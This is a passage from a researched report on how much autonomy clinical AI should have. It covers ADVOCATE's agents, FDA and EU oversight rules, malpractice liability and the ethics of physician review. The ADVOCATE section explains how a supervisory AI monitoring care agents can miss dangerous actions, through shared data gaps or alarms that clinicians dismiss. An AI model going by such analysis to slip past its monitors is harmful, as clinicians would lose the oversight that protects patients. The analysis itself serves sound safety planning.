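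Random sampling is still useful for measuring common problems, such as a tendency to skip the question about allergies. If that happened in 5% of renewals, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some examples. But sampling is a poor way to protect individual patients from rare mistakes. For those, the pilot has to rely on its limits, the AI's escalations, and pharmacists or patients who notice that something is wrong.

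A clinic could use the same effort better by sampling according to risk. If 50 of 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a 10% random sample takes 100 reviews and would include about five of them. Reviewing all 50, plus 5% of the other 950, takes about 98 reviews. The doctor sees every blood thinner renewal but learns less about the rest, so this is better than random sampling only if the clinic has correctly judged which drugs are dangerous.

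### ADVOCATE: a second AI as supervisor

If doctors cannot review every action and small samples miss rare errors, another option is to have a second AI check every action. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt at this. Its *ADVOCATE* program page describes AI agents that would autonomously adjust patients' appointments, medications, diet and exercise. A supervisory AI would monitor these agents once hospitals and clinics were using them.

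The program starts with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the body. Treatment needs frequent small adjustments, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. If a patient's scales showed a gain of two kilograms in three days, an agent might increase his water tablets, order a blood test and move his appointment from next month to Thursday, all before a nurse opened his chart. This would be A3 if the agent kept to fixed limits for each action, and A4 if it managed and adapted his plan over months.

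ARPA-H has chosen six teams:

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent that combines a clinical decision engine with a voice interface |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent that adds continuous monitoring to its existing health app |
| Updoc | Patient-facing agent whose proposed actions must pass rules written by clinicians |
| Stanford University | Supervisory AI |
| Duke University | Testing across five health systems and rural sites |
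| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics |

The program will last four years and cost $62.7 million. The teams building patient-facing agents must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and patient outcomes. Kaiser Permanente plans to run agents in shadow mode, like the silent trials described earlier, and to conduct randomized trials. This design is much stronger than relying on a company's own doctors to say whether they agree with its software, but it has not yet produced results.

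Stanford's supervisor will work in three stages that use progressively more computing power. It will filter for unusual cases, screen them against rules, and then use an auditing agent to investigate in depth and give reasons that a person can inspect. This avoids wasting computing power on a detailed investigation of every routine reminder. But if only cases that look unusual reach the later stages, the supervisor could miss a mistake that looks ordinary. For example, a standard dose increase can be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys began to fail yesterday.

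A supervising AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the AI it supervises. Suppose 100 of the agents' 10,000 weekly actions are dangerous, and the supervisor catches 90% of these when it has the necessary facts. If it always has them, ten dangerous actions get through. If half of the dangerous actions result from a fact missing from the records that both AIs use, the supervisor misses those 50 and five of the others, so 55 get through.

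Someone also has to check the supervisor's alarms. If the supervisor wrongly stops 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions, it raises 495 false alarms along with 90 correct ones. At two minutes each, checking them would take a clinician almost 20 hours a week, far less than the 333 hours needed to review all 10,000 actions. But about 85% of the alarms would be false, and clinicians might start dismissing them too quickly.

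### What remains for the doctor

In a design like this, doctors decide in advance what the agent may do and for whom, instead of approving each dose change. For heart failure, they might allow it to raise the dose of a water tablet by one step, but only in adults who have had a kidney test in the past month. Updoc's approach turns such limits into rules and checks each proposed action against them before it happens. A doctor who writes a bad rule can harm many more patients than one who misjudges a single dose.

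Doctors also decide when the agent must hand a case to a person. A rule might require it to call a nurse if a patient faints, if two readings contradict each other, or if a patient doesn't answer for 24 hours. Utah's results show why these rules need regular attention. Too many escalations waste doctors' time, and too few leave the software with cases it can't handle properly. The rules also have to name who receives cases at night, so that they don't sit in an unread inbox.

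The last decision is when to stop the system. Suppose an agent manages 2,000 patients who would otherwise each need ten minutes of a clinician's time a month. Suspending it would create about 333 hours of extra work a month, roughly two full-time jobs. A clinic that had cut those jobs might hesitate to switch the agent off, even with good reason. The clinic would need a way to suspend one function, such as dose changes, while the agent continued to send reminders.

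It also matters who can end the use of such a system. In Utah, either the AI office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time, for any reason. The licensing board, most of whose members are clinicians, could only ask for the agreement to be ended.

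## Law and liability: who must decide and who answers for the result

Utah relaxed its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but federal device law still applies there. That law also covers software that ranks or books patients anywhere in the United States. It is stricter for some tools than for others, depending partly on whether a clinician can check the tool's advice.

### Four criteria for escaping FDA review

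US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from this definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four criteria:

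1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
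4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Registered nurses count as health care professionals here, but a scheduler with no license or certification to provide care does not. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients remains a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products.

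The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, identifying the information it uses, and showing when data are missing. For example, when the software graded Joan Pruitt's breathlessness, it should have shown the nurse a warning that its data did not include the scanned letter about her knee replacement.

The FDA also takes automation bias into account. It reasons that people rely on software more when they must act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are.

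Under this approach, the FDA considers how much time a task allows but not how much time a clinic gives its staff. In its examples, the FDA looks for a user who is "expected to have sufficient time and training". A developer can reasonably expect this of a nurse who books routine visits, but a clinic can then give that nurse eighty bookings an hour. Even a user who is able to review advice may review it poorly, as Biro's experiment showed.

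### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The agency still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

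One of the FDA's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon. If the same software handled acute back pain after an accident, the agency would continue to oversee it. The FDA makes a similar distinction between a score for future cardiovascular risk and one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington emphasizes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Software that benefits from the new policy is therefore still a device, and the agency could start enforcing device requirements without new legislation. Covington and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) both point out that the guidance does not define "clinically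 appropriate".

The FDA also removed time-critical decision-making as a reason for failing the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. This makes little difference to tools for urgent decisions, because they still fail the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes much of the rest of the revision as reframing the agency's earlier positions.

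### A triage score, a follow-up plan and a scheduler

| Tool | Deciding point | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage score | The nurse must decide quickly | Device |
| Follow-up plan drafted for a doctor | Whether it offers options and shows its basis | Not a device if it does both |
| Appointment scheduler | Separate exclusion for administrative software | Not a device |

A triage score like TriageGO's could meet the first criterion, because the FDA does not generally treat vital signs taken once at arrival as a pattern. It would fail the fourth, even though the nurse is free to choose another level, because a triage nurse has only a few minutes to decide. The FDA's closest example, which it classifies as a device, is software that uses a patient's scan report and other information to recommend transfer to a major stroke center.

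For a follow-up plan, the FDA accepts a list of next steps for a professional to consider. Its example is a patient with chronic lung disease, for whom software might suggest an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. A draft that gave Dr. Brandt reasons for seeing Joan in one, two or four weeks would fit this description well. If the draft proposed only four weeks, it would have to rely on the new enforcement policy, which applies only when no other interval is appropriate. Dr. Brandt's change to one week suggests that four weeks was not the only appropriate interval.

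The preference for lists makes legal sense because a list leaves the doctor a choice, but lists may not improve the doctor's decisions. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, ranked lists gave radiologists no clear benefit.

If the clinic let the software send its plan straight to Joan, the exclusion would no longer apply, because the advice would go to a patient instead of a professional. Moving a tool from A2 to A3 on the autonomy gradient can therefore change its legal status even if its medical content stays the same.

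The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the statute's separate exclusion for software intended for "administrative support of a health care facility". The exclusion's examples include "appointment schedules", so the agency's online *Digital Health Policy Navigator* classifies such functions as "likely not a device". A device regulator would therefore probably never review predictive overbooking, even where it makes one racial group wait longer, although laws against discrimination might still apply.

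### When a scheduler also ranks urgency

Suppose one program grades Joan's breathlessness and then books her visit. The FDA judges each function separately, even if the vendor sells the whole product as a scheduler. The booking function therefore keeps its exclusion, but the grading function has to meet the four criteria by itself. It will probably fail them if its purpose is to find patients who need care within hours.

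The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* covers products that combine device and non-device functions. The Cures Act lets the agency assess how the unregulated part affects the regulated part. For Joan's clinic, this might mean checking whether the booking function could move a patient correctly marked "today" to Thursday.

Duke's Oncology Access Assistant, which recommends how soon a new cancer patient should be seen, is harder to classify. Duke could describe it as administrative because it applies written scheduling rules. But if its "schedule within" recommendation counts as medical, the software may not qualify for the decision support exclusion, which requires the user to be a health care professional. A new-patient coordinator may not be one. None of the FDA's examples settles how to classify the software. It would be odd for it to be exempt from review because a coordinator uses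 it, since a nurse would be better able to notice a mistake.

Congress allowed the FDA to bring excluded software back under device law if the agency finds, after following certain procedures, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

In the US, software can fall outside device regulation if clinicians are able to review its advice. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. A system stays in that category even if a person approves each case, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

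Emergency patient triage is high-risk under the Act. A triage tool that counts as a medical device can be classified as high-risk through product safety law, while other triage tools are classified through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The Commission's examples include software that prioritizes emergency department patients without assessing them clinically. They also include a tool that flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even though the call-taker decides which to answer first. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but requiring human involvement is not enough by itself.

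The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that appointment scheduling falls outside the emergency category because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". Software is still high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for preventive screening, such as a mammogram, because it then affects access to a public service.

The European Commission treats linked AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A scheduler that uses an emergency urgency score could therefore be part of a high-risk system. The FDA, by contrast, would assess the scoring and scheduling functions separately.

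The oversight duty itself is in *Article 14* of the Act. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every case. A system at A3 could comply if someone monitored it and could step in, as long as this oversight matched the risk. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for triage.

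Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful item on the list. Training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from flawed advice. A provider could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning and some training, without measuring how many errors the overseers catch.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late.

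| Type of triage tool | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Tools already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a private hospital could buy a triage tool in November 2027 and use the same version for years without the provider having to meet Article 14.

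Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists this as the general deadline for public-sector systems. But the date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a new tool sold to a public hospital in 2029 probably must comply earlier.

The rules for medical devices may change again. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (December 2025) would amend the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to these devices. The July amendments moved only machinery to a different part of that list.

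### State laws that reserve a decision for a professional

Some US states require a licensed professional to make certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data.

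The law lets software approve care on its own, since a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm the patient. Laws passed in Texas and Arizona in 2025 also focus on adverse decisions. A clinic could adopt a similar rule that lets software move a patient's appointment earlier but requires a nurse's approval to move it later. The rule would work less well in a full clinic, because giving one patient an earlier slot may push another into a later one.

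California's AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health, but not appointment scheduling or other administrative matters. Clinics must disclose the use of AI and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. If a doctor approves a faulty draft after a quick look, as many did in Biro's experiment, the patient receives the error with no notice that AI wrote it.

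A licensed reviewer isn't necessarily independent, as a Medicare pilot called WISeR shows. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have used AI to help decide whether certain treatments, including some nerve stimulators and knee operations, meet Medicare's coverage rules. A licensed clinician must make any decision against coverage. But this clinician works for the company, and Medicare pays the company a share of the savings from preventing unnecessary care.

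Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit a rejected request, so a company can't profit simply by refusing everything, but the reviewer's employer still has a financial interest in the decision. SB 1120 and WISeR both require a qualified person to review the software's output before a request is refused, but that person may work for the side that wants to limit spending. Joan's own doctor has different incentives and will often know her better, but can only request the treatment or challenge the decision.

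These rules specify who must review a decision but not how much time the reviewer needs. The draft Utah law of November 2026 would address this by requiring "meaningful review". If it passes in that form, a nurse's 45-second approval could put the clinic in breach even if the booking was correct.

### Malpractice after following or rejecting advice

Suppose the software grades Joan at level 4 and offers her a Friday appointment, the nurse approves it, and Joan collapses on Wednesday. To win a malpractice case, Joan would generally have to show that the nurse owed her a duty of care, gave care below the accepted standard, and caused her injury by doing so. Following the software would not by itself be a defense. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful nurse would have accepted the rating or first asked about recent operations.

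Joan could also sue the clinic. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and the clinic may itself have been negligent in allowing only 45 seconds per booking. If she sued the software's maker, she would probably argue that the product was defective because it didn't warn the nurse about the unread letter.

The maker might reply that the nurse was supposed to check. The FDA's fourth criterion encourages this defense, because a maker can avoid device regulation by designing and labeling its product for independent review. That label may then help the maker shift blame to the nurse.

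Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how a physician's position depends on the standard of care. These are their conclusions for cases in which the patient is injured:

| AI recommends | Physician | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows | No |
| Standard care | Rejects | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Follows | Yes |
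| Nonstandard care | Rejects | No |

On this analysis, physicians are safest from liability if they always provide standard care, whatever the AI recommends. They would then use the AI mainly to confirm what they already planned, and patients would not benefit when an unusual recommendation was right.

The standard of care may change as clinicians rely more on AI. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, approved a new restatement of malpractice law that gives less weight to customary practice and more to reasonable care. Under this approach, a doctor who ignored a well-tested tool might be negligent even if many colleagues ignored it too.

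Jurors may not reason as legal scholars expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected it. Accepting standard advice reduced the risk of liability, but rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce it. Participants seem to have given physicians some credit for following the AI as well as for following normal practice.

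In *Randomized Study of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

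That last result could matter in a case like Joan's. If a nurse rejects a correct flag, a jury will see that the software was right and the nurse was wrong, but it may judge the nurse differently after learning that most of the clinic's flags are false alarms. A clinic that has never measured its software's positive predictive value cannot offer this evidence.

Both experiments used short written cases, and participants decided alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. The results are better evidence of people's first reactions than of likely verdicts.

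Fear of those reactions could still affect care. Rejecting a recommendation leaves a clear record of disagreement with the software, while accepting one looks like routine work. Clinicians who worry about lawsuits may therefore accept doubtful advice, especially if it matches standard care. This would strengthen automation bias for reasons unrelated to trust in the software.

### The moral crumple zone

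In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator nearest to a failure can absorb the blame for it and protect the technological system, even though the operator had limited control over that system. Elish named this effect after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish also draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at the manual flying they had to do in an emergency.

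The nurse at Joan's clinic is in a similar position. The nurse didn't choose the software, decide to leave scanned letters out of it or set the pace of work, but the record shows a registered nurse's approval. The clinic's managers and the software's maker had more power to prevent the error. The nurse may still bear some blame, since an obvious emergency can be visible even in 45 seconds.

In a malpractice case, the clinic or its insurer will often pay the damages, but the nurse could still face an investigation by the licensing board, lose the job or have trouble finding another. Given the lack of studies that El Arab and colleagues noted, the moral crumple zone remains a plausible but unmeasured risk in nursing.

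### Utah's waiver and an insured AI

The Utah pilot moves some of this burden from individual clinicians to the company, Doctronic. The state has promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. The company controls the software's questions, limits and escalation rules, so it is better placed than any single doctor to prevent repeated errors.

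The waiver is narrower than immunity, since patients can still sue. It may not protect a doctor from discipline for approving an obviously dangerous renewal, because the doctor has done more than lend a name to it.

Utah cannot waive the FDA's rules either. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, Doctronic can argue that its software advises a professional. That argument becomes much weaker in the later phases, when the prescription reaches the pharmacy before any doctor has seen the case.

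Insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to compensate an injured patient, but the patient normally still has to prove fault. Courts would have to decide what counts as negligence by software. They could compare the software's decision with what a careful doctor would have done, or ask whether the company designed and tested the software properly. Under the second approach, a patient could lose the case even if the AI made a mistake that no competent doctor would make.

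An insurer might also act as a check, since it can charge more or refuse cover if a company relaxes its limits. But it needs evidence to set the price, and Phase One produces claims data only for renewals that doctors have approved. That data may be a poor guide to the risk once doctors stop approving them. An insurer also learns only about injuries that lead to a claim. If Joan had a bleed after an unsuitable renewal of her blood thinner, she might blame the drug and never ask whether a doctor or an AI had renewed it.

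## Should the doctor keep the last word? The ethical arguments

Courts and insurers can decide who pays after an injury, but they can't settle whether a doctor should have had the last word. Medical associations hold that a doctor should have it in almost every case. Some physicians, ethicists and investors now argue that this rule will soon harm patients.

### What the medical associations ask for

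The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) takes the stricter position. It calls for a "physician in the loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects a patient's care. Read literally, this rules out the arrangement at Joan Pruitt's clinic, where a nurse approves the urgency rating under a protocol.

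The same statement allows AI to perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability, and calls only for "appropriate human oversight" of administrative systems. A clinic that classes its scheduling software as administrative could therefore let the software decide how long Joan waits and still claim to comply.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is slightly less strict. Its standing policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), requires a qualified human in the loop for medical decisions "with few exceptions". This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Tyroch proposed going further, with model legislation to keep AI from obtaining an independent medical license.

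In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Although the AMA opposes autonomous systems, it is preparing for them. The delegates also asked it to study how regulators might license such systems, as Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports.

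### Owning a choice that no guideline settles

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, who has argued for moving clinicians "on the loop", published a defense of the doctor's role in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from a written case, but their argument is about deciding what to do next.

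Choosing a treatment, a test or a follow-up date means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines come from studies of certain populations, and many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that those studies did not cover. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

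Dr. Brandt made this kind of decision when he moved Joan's return visit to an earlier date because she had mixed up her tablets before. If the early visit leads to an unnecessary test that injures her, he can explain why he took that risk.

The American Medical Association makes a similar case in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It expects patients to keep relying on physicians for judgment and accountability, but says it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today.

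One reply is that an organization can also answer for outcomes, since a company can compensate an injured patient and correct its software. The AMA's own policy holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept that liability. Joan still wouldn't have a person who knows her and will see her again, but the nurse or covering doctor who approves her booking may not know her either.

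Another reply draws on Parsons and Rodman's own condition that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. A hurried signature doesn't meet that condition. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* cites ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each. Nobody can weigh a patient's circumstances in that time, so the ownership argument counts against nominal approval as well as autonomous AI.

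Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that requiring a doctor in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an AI tool flags a thyroid lump as highly suspicious, but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document and defend the decision, and risks a lawsuit if the tool was right. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the doctor can foresee the dilemma.

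Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found the same mismatch in their review of 140 studies. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, while two noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision.

Rodman's call for clinicians to move "on the loop" is hard to reconcile with the condition he and Parsons set, because a clinician who monitors a system does not reason about each case. The two positions are compatible if software handles diagnosis and routine steps while clinicians still make the choices that involve a trade-off for the patient. Someone would then have to identify those choices in advance, which is difficult because the date of a return visit can look routine until a doctor remembers that the patient mixes up her tablets.

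### When the last word costs health

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors reject the associations' position in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they expect a doctor who corrects it to make care worse, whether that doctor is in the loop or on the loop.

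A doctor can make results worse even while catching many errors. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor corrects half of the 100 errors. That adds 50 right answers. But if the doctor also replaces 10% of the 900 right answers with wrong ones, 90 patients lose a correct decision and the total falls to 860. For software that is right a share *a* of the time, review improves accuracy only if:

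> (1 − a) × share of errors corrected > a × share of right answers spoiled

If the software is 90% accurate and a doctor corrects half of its errors, review does more harm than good once the doctor also changes more than 5.6% of the right answers to wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, that limit falls to 0.5%, so a doctor reviewing more accurate software has to be more selective about what to change.

Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons to expect reviewers to fall short, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In about 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate. Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI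 improved results where people alone did better than AI, but made them significantly worse where AI alone did better.

In the review by Strong and colleagues, 121 of 140 studies (86%) reported positive results for teams of people and AI. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because most comparisons were with people working without AI, and a team can do better than a doctor but worse than the AI alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. Some of the positive results concerned speed or user acceptance, and Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness.

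Trials that include an AI-only result give a more direct answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. Everett and colleagues added an AI-only score to their comparison of AI-first and answer-first review. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* tested AI on reports of EMG, an examination of nerves and muscles.

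| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| *AI-Based EMG Reporting* | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The EMG doctors protected patients from a poor system. In Everett's trial the AI had the highest score, but its lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance. In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.24 times as high for assisted doctors as for the AI alone, but the confidence interval, from 0.45 to 3.44, allows for a large advantage for either. So these trials support the claim that doctors often add little to a good AI more clearly than the claim that they make it worse.

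According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* is more optimistic and argues that AI's pattern recognition and the clinician's sense of context can together outperform either alone. The triage nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did outperform the tool.

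Newer comparisons favor AI more strongly. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of tests in primary care cases, and physicians scored 66.9. Raters judged the choices poor or very poor in 4.7% of cases for Opus and 20.7% for physicians. These figures don't cover physicians working with AI. Penn LDI reports that raters at Cedars-Sinai considered 77% of the AI's treatment recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of physicians' decisions.

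Defenders of the doctor's role can answer that much of this evidence comes from tests that don't resemble clinical practice. In one study the essay cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right answer about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, but some comes from patients. In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, versus more than 56 days with standard care.

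Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who wrote the essay, also have a stake in the answer. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health. The medical associations have a stake too, because they represent people whose work autonomous AI could replace.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Most people would not, but a patient with chest pain may need physical care, such as someone to put in a drip or open a blocked artery. The essay's claim covers only cognitive tasks, so it would apply to Joan's urgency rating but not to the care she receives after she arrives.

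Accuracy figures also usually count all errors equally. A nurse who spots one clot in the lung but sends several healthy people for a scan may do more good than harm, so a review that lowers accuracy could still save lives. Trials would need to weight each error by the harm it causes in order to show whether this happens.

### Questions with an answer and questions about aims

Emanuel's argument is most persuasive when someone can later check the answer. A scan can show whether Joan has a clot. If the software is better than Dr. Brandt at deciding who needs that scan, letting him overrule it leads to more missed clots or needless scans.

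Other choices cannot be checked this way. Suppose Joan no longer drives, and a visit to the clinic means two buses each way. A nurse could phone her instead, but would be slightly more likely to miss a problem. There is no reference standard for how much added risk is worth accepting to avoid the trip. The better plan depends on how Joan feels about the buses and the risk.

Many departures from guidelines have nothing to do with a patient's aims, although Parsons and Rodman are right that some do. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working without AI followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations. When they departed from one, they had usually left out something useful, such as a test, a first-line treatment or a safety check. After they saw the AI's advice, adherence rose to 70%, and on specialist cases it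 doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. If the departures had been deliberate, the doctors would presumably have kept to them.

The same physicians accepted only some of the AI's suggestions and made very few harmful changes, which is how a doctor's last word ought to work. The Boston study of AMIE also gives some support to the doctor's role, since raters found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective than the AI's.

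Still, the argument from aims supports the patient's authority more directly than the doctor's. Joan knows best how much she minds two bus rides. A doctor who knows her may help her think it through, but may also guess wrongly, and software could ask her. For choices like this, the doctor has a good claim to advise Joan and refuse unsafe requests, but a weaker claim to decide for her.

### If the alternative is no care

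In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle defends the Utah pilot by arguing that requiring a doctor's approval protects only patients who have access to a doctor. Missed medication leads to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable US medical costs, and he attributes about 30% of that to people who can't get a renewal. He says the problem disproportionately affects poor, rural and older Americans.

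One objection is that poorer patients may bear the risk of the cheaper service. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, welcomes anything that keeps patients on their long-term drugs, but he worries that AI could become the default for people on Medicaid while wealthier patients keep longer visits with a doctor who knows them. Robert Wachter, whose book Emanuel and his co-authors criticize, expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

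Both arguments can be right. Suppose a town has 1,000 patients, but its doctors have time for only 600. Suppose also that serious harm occurs in 3 per 1,000 patients under a doctor's care, 5 per 1,000 with AI alone, and 20 per 1,000 with no care.

| Arrangement | See a doctor | AI alone | No care | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor must approve everything | 600 | 0 | 400 | 9.8 |
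| AI treats those without a doctor | 600 | 400 | 0 | 3.8 |
| The town then halves its doctors' time | 300 | 700 | 0 | 4.4 |

The strict rule causes the most harm here. But once AI fills the gap, the town has a reason to save money by spending less on doctors, and doing so raises the risk for 300 people from 3 to 5 per 1,000. If AI alone turned out to be safer than a doctor, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect, the patients in "economy class" would get the better care.

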